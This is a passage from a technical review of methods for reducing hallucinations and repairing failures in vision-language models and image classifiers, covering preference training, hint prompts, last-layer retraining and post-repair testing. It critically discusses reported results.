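With δ = 0, this loss rises whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was before training. The full method, mDPO, adds both losses to the ordinary loss. In the table, "objects covered" is the share of an image's objects that the model's description mentions.

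| Model and training | Descriptions with an absent object | Objects covered | Hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B, before | 43.0% | 75.6% | 58% |
| Bunny 3B, plain DPO | 44.3% | 74.1% | 56% |
| Bunny 3B, mDPO | 27.0% | 67.4% | 42% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, before | 54.7% | 51.8% | 57% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, plain DPO | 49.0% | 55.1% | 65% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, mDPO | 35.7% | 52.4% | 54% |

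Bunny mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture in 40.3% of its descriptions when trained without the image pairs and in 34.3% when trained without the anchor, so the image pairs contributed more. About half of its overall gain over plain DPO on MMHal-Bench came from questions that contain a false claim about the picture, on which its average score rose from 1.50 to 4.17 out of 6. On questions about attributes, mDPO scored slightly lower than plain DPO, and both scored lower than the model before preference training.

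One weakness of the MMHal-Bench figures is that GPT-4 judged the answers from incomplete text descriptions of the images. Yu and colleagues had found GPT-4 unreliable at spotting hallucinations on this benchmark and used human judges instead. Wang and colleagues also asked experts to compare Bunny's answers after the two kinds of training, and the experts judged the answers after mDPO training at least as good in 89% of cases.

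*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the idea of changing only the image and extends it to several rejected images. The no-image test would also be useful for checking corrections, because a model could learn from text alone that annotators tend to delete things.

### 120,000 human comparisons

Another approach is to collect many more human labels. For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) employed more than 50 annotators for two months. For each of about 30,000 questions, annotators scored several models' answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranked them, and gave reasons. They wrote a good answer if all the answers were bad, and added errors to one if all were equally good.

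The 120,000 comparisons in the set come from these 30,000 rankings, because a ranking of four answers yields up to six pairs. The 9,575 image questions with long answers still took roughly 960 to 1,280 hours, since each took an average of six minutes according to the appendix, or more than eight according to the main text.

The benefits were largest in safety and conversation. After training, LLaVA-OV-7B's average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9%, and its win rate against other models in conversation rose from 15.2% to 37.2%. Hallucination hardly changed. The share of descriptions that mentioned an object absent from the image fell from 44.0% to 41.7%, and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench stayed at 38.5%. Scores on three benchmarks with realistic, often high-resolution images fell by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points.

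Zhang and colleagues wanted to improve many abilities at once, and a ranking that combines helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics provides little training signal about absent objects in particular. The answers they compared also came from other models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rejected ones did not contain LLaVA-OV-7B's own mistakes. Because of these differences, the results do not show that 1,400 corrections are more useful than 120,000 comparisons.

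The annotators' written reasons offer some further evidence that models learn more from detailed feedback than from rankings alone. A reward model trained only on the rankings picked the better answer in 75% of 170 test pairs. Training the model to write the annotators' reasons before scoring raised this to 79%, and having GPT-4o expand the reasons first raised it to 85%. But the first gain is only about seven pairs, and the second depends on GPT-4o as well as on people.

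Zhang and colleagues argue that human labels are much better than reward-model labels. In their experiment, LLaVA-OV-7B wrote eight answers per question and a reward model ranked them. Training on pairs from these rankings did far worse than training on the human-labeled set. But the human-labeled set contained answers from stronger models, so the experiment changed the source of the answers as well as the source of the labels.

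### Labels from other models

Most recent projects use AI-made labels because they are much cheaper than human ones. RLAIF-V, from 2024, has VLMs score another VLM's answers to the same question and turns the scores into preference pairs. Other methods avoid judging answers by deliberately making one worse. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) adds invented objects to the model's own descriptions. This needs no human annotation, so its dataset could grow from 23,000 images to 130,000.

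Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models*, control how bad the worse answer is. At each token, they mix the model's predictions with and without the image:

$$t = (1 - h)\,t_c + h\,t_u,$$

where t_c is the distribution over the next token when the model sees the image, t_u the distribution when it does not, and h a number between 0 and 1. With h near 1, the model mostly guesses from the text. CLIP then checks each pair, and the program swaps the labels if CLIP finds the supposedly worse description closer to the image. The paper reports that the trained model both made fewer false claims and mentioned more of what was in the image.

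Training a model on a stronger model's answers can make it hallucinate more, even if those answers are better than its own. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V. The fine-tuned model mentioned far more objects, but the share of its answers with a hallucinated object rose from 21.9% to 45.2%, above the original Muffin model's 33.6%. It had learned to write descriptions as detailed as GPT-4V's without being able to recognize as much in an image.

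*Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun et al., 2026) has the model correct its own descriptions. Object detectors and two larger VLMs check each object, attribute and relation in a description. The model removes or replaces what they reject and adds missing details, and they check the new version. This resembles RLHF-V, with programs replacing the human annotators. In a test on 200 descriptions, LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned its own corrections about the same likelihood as its original text, but assigned GPT-4V's corrections a much lower one. Training on GPT-4V's corrections would therefore also teach it a different style.

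The paper says its 5,200 pairs are about 25 times less data than LLaVA-RLHF used. That comparison is based on LLaVA-RLHF's 122,000 examples, which were ordinary instruction data according to Yu and colleagues. LLaVA-RLHF used 10,000 human preferences, only about twice the paper's 5,200 pairs.

The rule for combining AI judges greatly affects how many bad preference pairs get through. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) keeps a pair if either of two judges approves it, whereas Lim and colleagues accept a verdict only if both checkers agree. Suppose each judge wrongly approves 20% of bad pairs and their errors are independent. The first rule would let through 36% of the bad pairs and the second 4%. In practice, judges tend to make the same mistakes, so the second rule would let through more than 4%.

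People can also check AI-made answers instead of writing their own. For *DreamRealm* (2026), 12 professional annotators decided whether the image supported each proposed response, and the team discarded uncertain cases. Each annotator reviewed 500 responses an hour, or about one every seven seconds, at a cost of 0.0568 yuan per response. At that rate, one annotator could check 1,400 responses in less than three hours for about 80 yuan. Seven seconds may be enough to check a short answer, but it is hardly enough for a 64-word description with two or three subtle errors.

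### How results change with the number of labels

In RLHF-V, hallucination kept falling as the number of human corrections grew to 1,400, and Yu and colleagues expected more data to help. This is one of the few experiments on VLMs that vary only the number of human labels. Zhang and colleagues ran their smaller experiments on a fifth of their data, or 24,000 comparisons, and expected the results to differ only slightly from those on the full set. If they were right, most of the benefit came from those 24,000 comparisons.

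Recent experiments more often vary the number of AI-made labels. When Lim and colleagues increased their set from 600 to 10,900 pairs, the hallucination rate fell from 38.6% to 10.6%. Wang and colleagues found that more AI-labelled pairs helped mDPO but not plain DPO, which suggests that extra data helps little if the model can learn the preferences without the image.

More AI labels can also make a model worse. *DeDPO* (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a fixed set of 1,200 human-labelled pairs and a growing number of AI-labelled ones. With plain DPO, the score from a model of human preferences peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI-labelled pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. With the paper's method, which corrects for errors in the AI labels, the score stayed at about 21.9 or slightly above. These differences are small, but they are consistent with how often AI labels disagree with human ones.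 A Qwen model agreed with people on about 80% of pairs, while CLIP agreed on about 50%, no better than guessing. If CLIP is equally unreliable on descriptions, Deng and colleagues' check may swap as many right labels as wrong ones.

At the low end, *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) trained Janus-Pro-7B, which both answers questions about images and generates them, on 150 to 288 preference pairs. The DPO loss on text answers fell from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.219, but image generation did not improve. CLIP scores for how well the images matched their prompts fell slightly with both 150 and 288 pairs. The paper concludes that the cause is the way the model represents images as tokens, rather than a lack of data. That may be right, but a range of 150 to 288 pairs is too narrow to show that thousands would not help.

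A model can reach a low loss by memorising the preference pairs or picking up a superficial difference between the preferred and rejected answers, without learning what people wanted. *DA-DPO* found signs of overfitting even with LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 human choices. On the same data, giving more weight to difficult pairs beat plain DPO on most benchmarks.

### Better perception or fewer claims

A model can hallucinate less by interpreting images more accurately or by making fewer claims. As Lim and colleagues increased their training set from 600 pairs to 10,900, the share of objects that the descriptions covered fell from 48.3% to 37.8%. The table shows their models trained on the standard sets of 5,200 and 4,600 pairs. Writing less does not help a model answer the yes/no questions, which are about objects, attributes and relations in a picture.

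| Model | Descriptions with an absent object | Objects covered | Yes/no questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 51.4% | 50.5% | 78.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, after | 12.2% | 40.8% | 82.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, before | 50.4% | 51.3% | 80.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, after | 11.3% | 40.4% | 80.4% |

After training, the larger model mentioned absent objects in less than a quarter as many descriptions, but it did not improve on the yes/no questions. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 54% to 58%. The training seems to have made its descriptions more cautious. The smaller model did learn something about images, mainly about relations, where its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 66.6%. Training on thousands of corrected descriptions barely improved its counting, with accuracy on questions about numbers rising from 80.7% to 81.0%.

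Users sometimes want caution. For a blind person relying on a description to cross a road, an invented crossing is worse than an unmentioned bench. But caution doesn't help them if the model stops mentioning the obstacle in front of them. Reducing invented objects also doesn't have to reduce coverage. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO cut mentions of absent objects by about a third and mentioned slightly more of the real ones than before. In Lim and colleagues' comparison, oDPO, which uses masks to focus training on individual objects, also improved on both measures, with 34.3% of descriptions containing an absent object and a coverage of 53.4%.

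## Repairing one failure and checking what else changed

Preference training can affect everything a model writes. A developer who already knows the failure pattern may need only a narrower repair, such as changing the prompt or a single layer of the model. The developer then has to test that the failure is gone and run far more tests to check that nothing else has become worse.

### Hints in the prompt

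Developers who use a VLM through a company's servers usually cannot change its weights, but they can change its prompt. Hou and colleagues, whose classifier predicted a VLM's errors from the image and question, also trained a small VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, to write hints. From the image and question, it writes one to three short hints to put before the question. At least one hint must contrast two plausible answers, and none may reveal the right one.

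In one example, three people were sitting in a fire engine, and Claude 4.5 Haiku called them firefighters. The hint was to check whether they wore uniforms and helmets or summer clothes and sunglasses. Haiku then correctly answered "visitors".

Training the hint writer took four steps.

1. Three VLMs answered 17,056 questions from an existing dataset three times each. For each VLM, the team kept the questions it got right every time or wrong every time.
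2. GPT-5, which had the right answer, wrote a hint. A second GPT-5 call removed anything that gave the answer away, and the VLM tried the question again, for up to three rounds.
3. The small VLM learned to imitate the hints that had led to right answers.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the small VLM for the effect of its own hints. It earned 1 point if a wrong answer became right and nothing if a right answer stayed right. It lost half a point if a wrong answer stayed wrong and a full point if a right answer became wrong.

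The calls to commercial models cost about $260, and the training took 11 hours on one graphics processor. The method needs a large labelled dataset but no new human answers. The table shows results on 1,145 new questions. The hint writer had trained with only the first three VLMs.

| VLM | Accuracy without hints | Accuracy with hints | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
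| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 78.3% | 84.3% | 49.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.9% | 90.6% | 61.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 84.4% | 88.1% | 45.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 91.0% | 91.6% | 37.9% | 3.1% |

If B is the accuracy without hints, R the share of wrong answers corrected and H the share of right answers lost, accuracy changes by

$$(1-B)R - BH.$$

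For Haiku, this means the hints corrected about 123 answers and spoiled 54. For Opus, they corrected 39 and spoiled 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A stronger model has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Some answers would also have changed without any hint, because a VLM does not always give the same answer twice.

One hint writer can help several models because their errors overlap. Two VLMs both failed on 32 to 37% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. The hints raised accuracy by 0.2 to 2.3 points on five VLMs that were not used in training. The hint writer also helped on three other question sets without further training. The largest gain was 11.5 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on RealWorldQA, which consists largely of pictures taken from vehicles.

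Naming the type of error was not enough to improve all three VLMs. In another test, Hou and colleagues put only the category of the error, such as "spatial relation", in front of each question the VLM had got wrong. For the other questions, they told the VLM to think step by step. Haiku's accuracy fell by 2.1 points, while the other two VLMs gained 0.5 and 2.4.

The hints may work partly by ruling out options. In all three published examples of a successful hint, the first remark contrasts the right answer with the wrong one the VLM had given, which leaves two of the four options. If every hint did this, someone could guess right half the time from the hint and the options alone. Small text models trained to answer from only the hint and the options stayed close to 25%, so either the examples are not typical or the text models were too weak to use the hints. The team tested only multiple-choice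 questions, and it would be harder for a hint to narrow down the answers to an open question.

### Text in place of missing images

A classifier that fails on waterbirds photographed on land could be trained on more such photographs, but there may be few of them. In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) trained on sentences instead. Their method, DrML, works on classifiers that take CLIP embeddings as input.

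CLIP places a picture and its caption in the same space, but with an offset between them. Let x be the embedding of the picture, y that of the caption, and g = x − y. The team found that g is nearly constant, especially when averaged over a class, and at right angles to the directions in which the embeddings vary. A linear classifier with weights w gives the picture the score

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot y + w \cdot g.$$

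Because g is the same for every picture, it does not help tell classes apart, and regularised training leaves w with almost no component along g. The last term is then close to zero, so the caption gets nearly the same score as the picture.

A linear classifier trained to recognise 80 kinds of object from image embeddings was less accurate on caption embeddings. Its average F1 was 0.68 on images and 0.54 on captions. Subtracting the average image embedding from each image embedding, and doing the same for captions with their own average, raised the score on captions to 0.62.

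To repair the classifier, a person first lists attributes that matter for the task, such as bird species and places. A program combines these attributes into sentences, and the classifier's results on the sentences predict where it will fail on images. The program then writes many more sentences about the failing combinations, and the classifier trains further on the embeddings of these sentences.

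The team tried this on a classifier trained on photographs in which 95% of waterbirds were on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.3% | 55.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 65.2% | 82.7% |
| Waterbirds on water | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on land | 99.8% | 98.9% |

The small loss in the last row affects the largest share of landbirds. If 5% of landbirds are on water, as in the training data, the repair gains 0.05 × 17.5 ≈ 0.87 points from them and loses 0.95 × 0.86 ≈ 0.82 points on the rest, so overall accuracy on landbirds stays at about 98.1%. The repair is still worthwhile if errors on landbirds on water matter more than errors on other landbirds, or if landbirds on water will be more common in use than in training.

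JTT, which retrains on the images a first model got wrong, reached 58.7% accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land. This was slightly better than the text-based repair, although Zhang and colleagues write that their method outperforms JTT. GroupDRO reached 73.7% on this group but requires a background label for every training image. On a second task, telling men from women after training on few Black faces, the text-based repair raised accuracy on Black faces only from 90.0% to 90.8%.

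Using sentences to predict failures can also flag failures that do not exist. In a test with coloured shapes, the predicted accuracy on pink triangles was about 50%, and the paper lists this as a correctly identified failure. But the classifier was right on 98.6% of actual images of them. Testing it on a few real or generated images would have shown that no repair was needed. The method is also of little use for properties that are hard to put into words, such as texture or orientation.

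### Retraining only the last layer

The earlier layers of an image classifier compute features, and the last layer weighs them to choose a class. A classifier that mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird may have detected the bird's shape but given too much weight to the background. Researchers call the background a shortcut because it correlates with the correct class in the training data but isn't what the classifier is meant to identify.

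In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed correcting only these weights, a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR). The developer trains the classifier as usual, freezes everything but the last layer, and retrains that layer on a balanced set of held-out images. In the bird example, the set would contain equal numbers of each bird on each background. The background then doesn't help predict the bird, so the last layer has to rely on other features. For a ResNet-50 classifier with two classes, this changes about 4,000 of more than 20 million weights. However, somebody has to know which shortcut is causing the errors and label the background of every image in the balanced set.

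Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, replaced these human labels with guesses by other models.

1. A linear map translates the classifier's features into CLIP's space.
2. For one class, a program averages the translated features of the images the classifier got right, and subtracts the average for those it got wrong.
3. It retrieves the 200 captions closest to this difference, or 100 sentences from reports in the case of medical images. For waterbirds, they mentioned the ocean, boats and docks.
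4. GPT-4o reads the sentences, without seeing any image, and proposes attributes on which the classifier may depend. It also writes five test sentences per attribute.
5. The program checks whether the classifier does worse on images that match the test sentences badly. If the error rate is at least 10 points higher than for the whole class, it accepts the attribute.
6. Each image receives a pseudo-label, a machine-made guess about whether it shows the attribute.
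7. For each attribute, the program uses the pseudo-labels to balance a held-out set and retrains the last layer on it, as in DFR. This produces one last layer per attribute.

The method still needs the correct class of each image and a collection of captions or reports, but another model can write the captions. GPT-4o cost about $28 in total. When Ghosh and colleagues gave LADDER patient records and image settings instead of captions, it found that a breast-cancer classifier was 19.5 points more accurate for patients over 70 than for other patients, which no caption would have revealed.

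The usual measure for these repairs is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group for which the classifier does worst.

| Task | No repair | DFR | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 69.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| Blond hair | 62.2% | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| Collapsed lungs | 60.3% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| Breast cancer | 69.8% | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| Breast abnormalities | 45.6% | 68.1% | 82.5% |

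Surprisingly, pseudo-labels did better than human labels. This may be partly because LADDER has several last layers to choose from and DFR has only one, so the table does not show how good the pseudo-labels are. The paper also reports zero spread across runs for every method on the three medical tasks, which makes it hard to tell how stable these results are.

The rule for choosing among the last layers also has a weakness. For each new image, the program uses the layer for the attribute that the image matches best. This works for an image of a waterbird in a bamboo forest if "bamboo forest" is on the list of attributes. But an image of a patient with a collapsed lung and no chest drain matches "chest drain" poorly, so the program may choose a layer that it balanced for another attribute.

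DFR and LADDER were both demonstrated on image classifiers, and neither transfers easily to a VLM that answers in words. The last layer of such a VLM chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so there is no short list of classes to balance. LADDER also still requires people, because specialists such as doctors are expected to confirm a proposed bias before anyone acts on it.

### When the failure moves

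A displaced failure is one that appears or grows elsewhere after a repair. Li, Evtimov and colleagues described this problem for image classifiers in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). Images contain several shortcuts at once, and reducing a classifier's reliance on one can increase its reliance on another.

Suppose a classifier recognises waterbirds partly by water and partly by boats. A developer balances the backgrounds so that water no longer helps the classifier, but most of the remaining boats still appear with waterbirds. Retraining may then make the classifier rely on boats more than before. Its accuracy may rise on waterbirds without water and fall on landbirds next to boats.

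According to Ghosh and colleagues, repairs that improve the worst group increase errors in other groups. Li, Evtimov and colleagues propose a remedy that combines several models, but it requires the developer to know the shortcuts beforehand. LADDER reportedly did better on UrbanCars, a benchmark with several shortcuts, without requiring that knowledge.

The shifted peak on Sagar and colleagues' map of Stable Diffusion may be another displaced failure. Hints can create a new pattern of errors without any change to the model. Hou and colleagues examined 40 cases in which a hint turned a right answer into a wrong one. Most often, the hint had directed the VLM to something prominent in the foreground that was irrelevant to the question.

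A small increase in errors elsewhere can outweigh a large improvement because "elsewhere" is usually most of what the model does. If the repaired pattern makes up a share w of all use, its failure rate goes from f₀ to f₁, and errors elsewhere rise by δ, the overall error rate changes by

$$\Delta = w\,(f_1 - f_0) + (1-w)\,\delta.$$

Take a pattern that makes up 2% of use, and a repair that cuts its failure rate from 50% to 10% but raises errors elsewhere by one percentage point. Then

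$$\Delta = 0.02 \times (-0.40) + 0.98 \times 0.01 = -0.0080 + 0.0098 = +0.0018.$$

In 100,000 uses, the repair prevents 800 failures and causes 980 new ones, so the overall error rate rises by 0.18 percentage points. The overall rate would stay the same if the error rate elsewhere rose by about 0.82 points.

This calculation counts all errors equally. If a failure in the repaired pattern does at least 1.23 times as much harm as an average failure elsewhere, the repair is worth making after all. It would almost certainly be worth making for a car that ignores cyclists, but probably not for a model that misjudges the colour of doughnuts.

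### What to test after a repair

A developer needs five tests to find out whether a repair worked and what it made worse. For example, the developer might be repairing a VLM that failed to stop for barriers in fog.

1. **Fresh examples of the pattern.** These should be new scenes with a barrier in fog that neither the search nor the training has used. Good results on the old scenes may only mean that the model has memorised them.
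2. **Nearby patterns.** The tester changes one concept at a time, for example to a barrier in rain or a cyclist in fog. Some scenes should call for the opposite answer, such as an empty road in fog, because a model that now stops whenever it sees fog would pass the first test perfectly.
3. **General benchmarks.** Both versions of the model answer the same broad set of inputs, ideally a sample of real use. The results for each ability should be reported separately, since an average can hide a loss.
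4. **A judge that played no part in the training.** If the judge that selected the training examples also grades the result, the model may simply have learned what that judge overlooks.
5. **A new search.** The same search runs against the repaired model with the same budget, and starts afresh instead of from the old list of failures. This is the only one of the five tests that can find a failure nobody thought to look for.

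The number of inputs needed depends on the size of the change and on whether both versions answer the same inputs. About 20 examples per version are enough for an 80% chance of confirming a fall from 50% to 10% at the 5% significance level. Detecting a rise in general errors from 10% to 11% takes about 15,000 inputs per version if the two versions answer different inputs. If they answer the same inputs, and 2% of the answers become worse while 1% become better, about 2,400 inputs are enough. A test with a few hundred will probably miss the rise, even though it is large enough to cancel out the repair in the example above.

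### Search and repair of a small VLM

In *VisionPsy-Nano*, Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) report most of these tests for a 460-million-parameter VLM that runs on a phone. They trained the public model nanoVLM on broad data, then on data for specific abilities such as reading documents. They then used a much larger VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, to search the trained model for weaknesses.

The search started from a list of 13 suspected weaknesses that people had written. In each round, the larger VLM received 21 images and wrote up to four questions about each, aimed at the weaknesses on the list. The small model answered, and the larger model graded the answers with access to the image. At the end of the round, the larger model rewrote the list based on the 40 most recent failures.

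The program chose the images from 52 sources, with the probability of source s proportional to

$$\frac{\epsilon}{|S|} + (1-\epsilon)\,\hat{r}_s,$$

where |S| is the number of sources, r̂ₛ the failure rate on source s so far, and ε = 0.35 the share meant for exploration. The share is only that large if the failure rates are scaled to add up to 1. With unscaled rates of around 78%, exploration would fall to about 1%.

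After 300 rounds and 18,148 questions, the list had grown to 37 weaknesses. The 24 new ones included miscounting in cluttered scenes, mixing up the rows and columns of tables, and answering simple sums with gibberish. The larger VLM also made the original entries more specific, for example by replacing a general suspicion about reading numbers with a list of observed mistakes, such as reading "35%" as "39". The small model's answers to these targeted questions were at least partly wrong 78.3% of the time.

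All 24 new weaknesses were on the list by round 51, and the next 10,872 graded questions added none. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that the search was saturated. But it may have found nothing new because the larger VLM had instructions to attack weaknesses already on the list. The treatment of geometry and multi-step maths, one of the original 13 suspicions, supports this explanation. The paper describes the suspicion as unsupported by the evidence, but the search asked no targeted questions about it, and the paper's own examples of the finished model's failures include a geometry problem.

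Only after the search was complete did the team train the model. They trained six copies, each on failures in one area plus two million earlier examples, and merged the copies into one model. The larger VLM wrote the new training material around answers already in the datasets, so the repair required no new human labels. A final stage of preference training targeted unsafe answers and "doom loops", in which the model repeats a phrase until it runs out of space.

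| Version | Average of 17 benchmarks | Following instructions (MM-IFEval) | Maths with images (MathVista) | Doom loops in 395 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original nanoVLM | 54.9 | 20.2 | 33.3 | 4 |
| After broad training | 60.0 | 17.0 | 50.2 | – |
| After training on specific abilities | 61.3 | 42.9 | 45.3 | – |
| After merging the six copies | 62.3 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 17 |
| After preference training | 62.3 | 42.3 | 48.9 | 1 |

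The last column shows a displaced failure in a VLM. The average score rose at every stage up to the merger, while doom loops became about four times as common, going from 4 to 17. That increase is unlikely to be chance. The benchmarks could not reveal it because their answers are too short for a loop to develop. In a second model, which uses fewer tokens per image, the count went from 4 to 6, which could well be chance.

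The published counts cover only three of the five versions, so the increase may have come from the targeted repair or from the broad training before it. The search also did not find the problem by itself, since doom loops were among the 13 weaknesses that people had suspected from the start.

The average also hides smaller shifts. Training on specific abilities raised the score for following instructions by 26 points but lowered the score for maths with images by 5. The losses were larger when the team trained on the new material alone, with the score for documents falling from 71.3 to 61.8 and the score for visual perception from 60.9 to 54.1. Mixing in the earlier data and using different learning rates for different parts of the model kept these scores at 70.9 and 61.7. Replaying old examples is therefore a sensible default for any repair that changes many weights.

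The search seems to have contributed little to the benchmark results. Of the 7.4-point gain, 6.4 points came before it and only 1.0 after. The team compared copies trained on the discovered failures with copies trained on equally large random samples. For documents, the best copy trained on failures scored 72.5 and the best trained on random samples scored 70.3, compared with 70.9 for the model before this training. In the other three areas, the differences were at most 0.7 points. Even the difference for documents may be partly due to the material written by the larger VLM rather than to the choice of failures.

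The evaluation was not fully independent of the training. Qwen3.6-27B found the failures, wrote training material and graded part of the benchmarks. The team repeated the benchmark grading with two OpenAI models, and the lead over the best competing model stayed at 2.7 to 2.9 points. The team did no such check for doom loops, and the same rules that selected the training pairs also counted the loops afterwards. A model that had learned to repeat itself in a way the rules miss would therefore be counted as fixed. Qwen was the only judge in the safety tests, which included no harmless requests and so could not reveal needless refusals.

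The paper does not report the most important test, a second search for weaknesses in the finished model. The 300 rounds ran against the model before the targeted repair. The finished model reads documents somewhat better on the benchmarks, but these don't measure how many of the 37 weaknesses remain or whether the repair created others.
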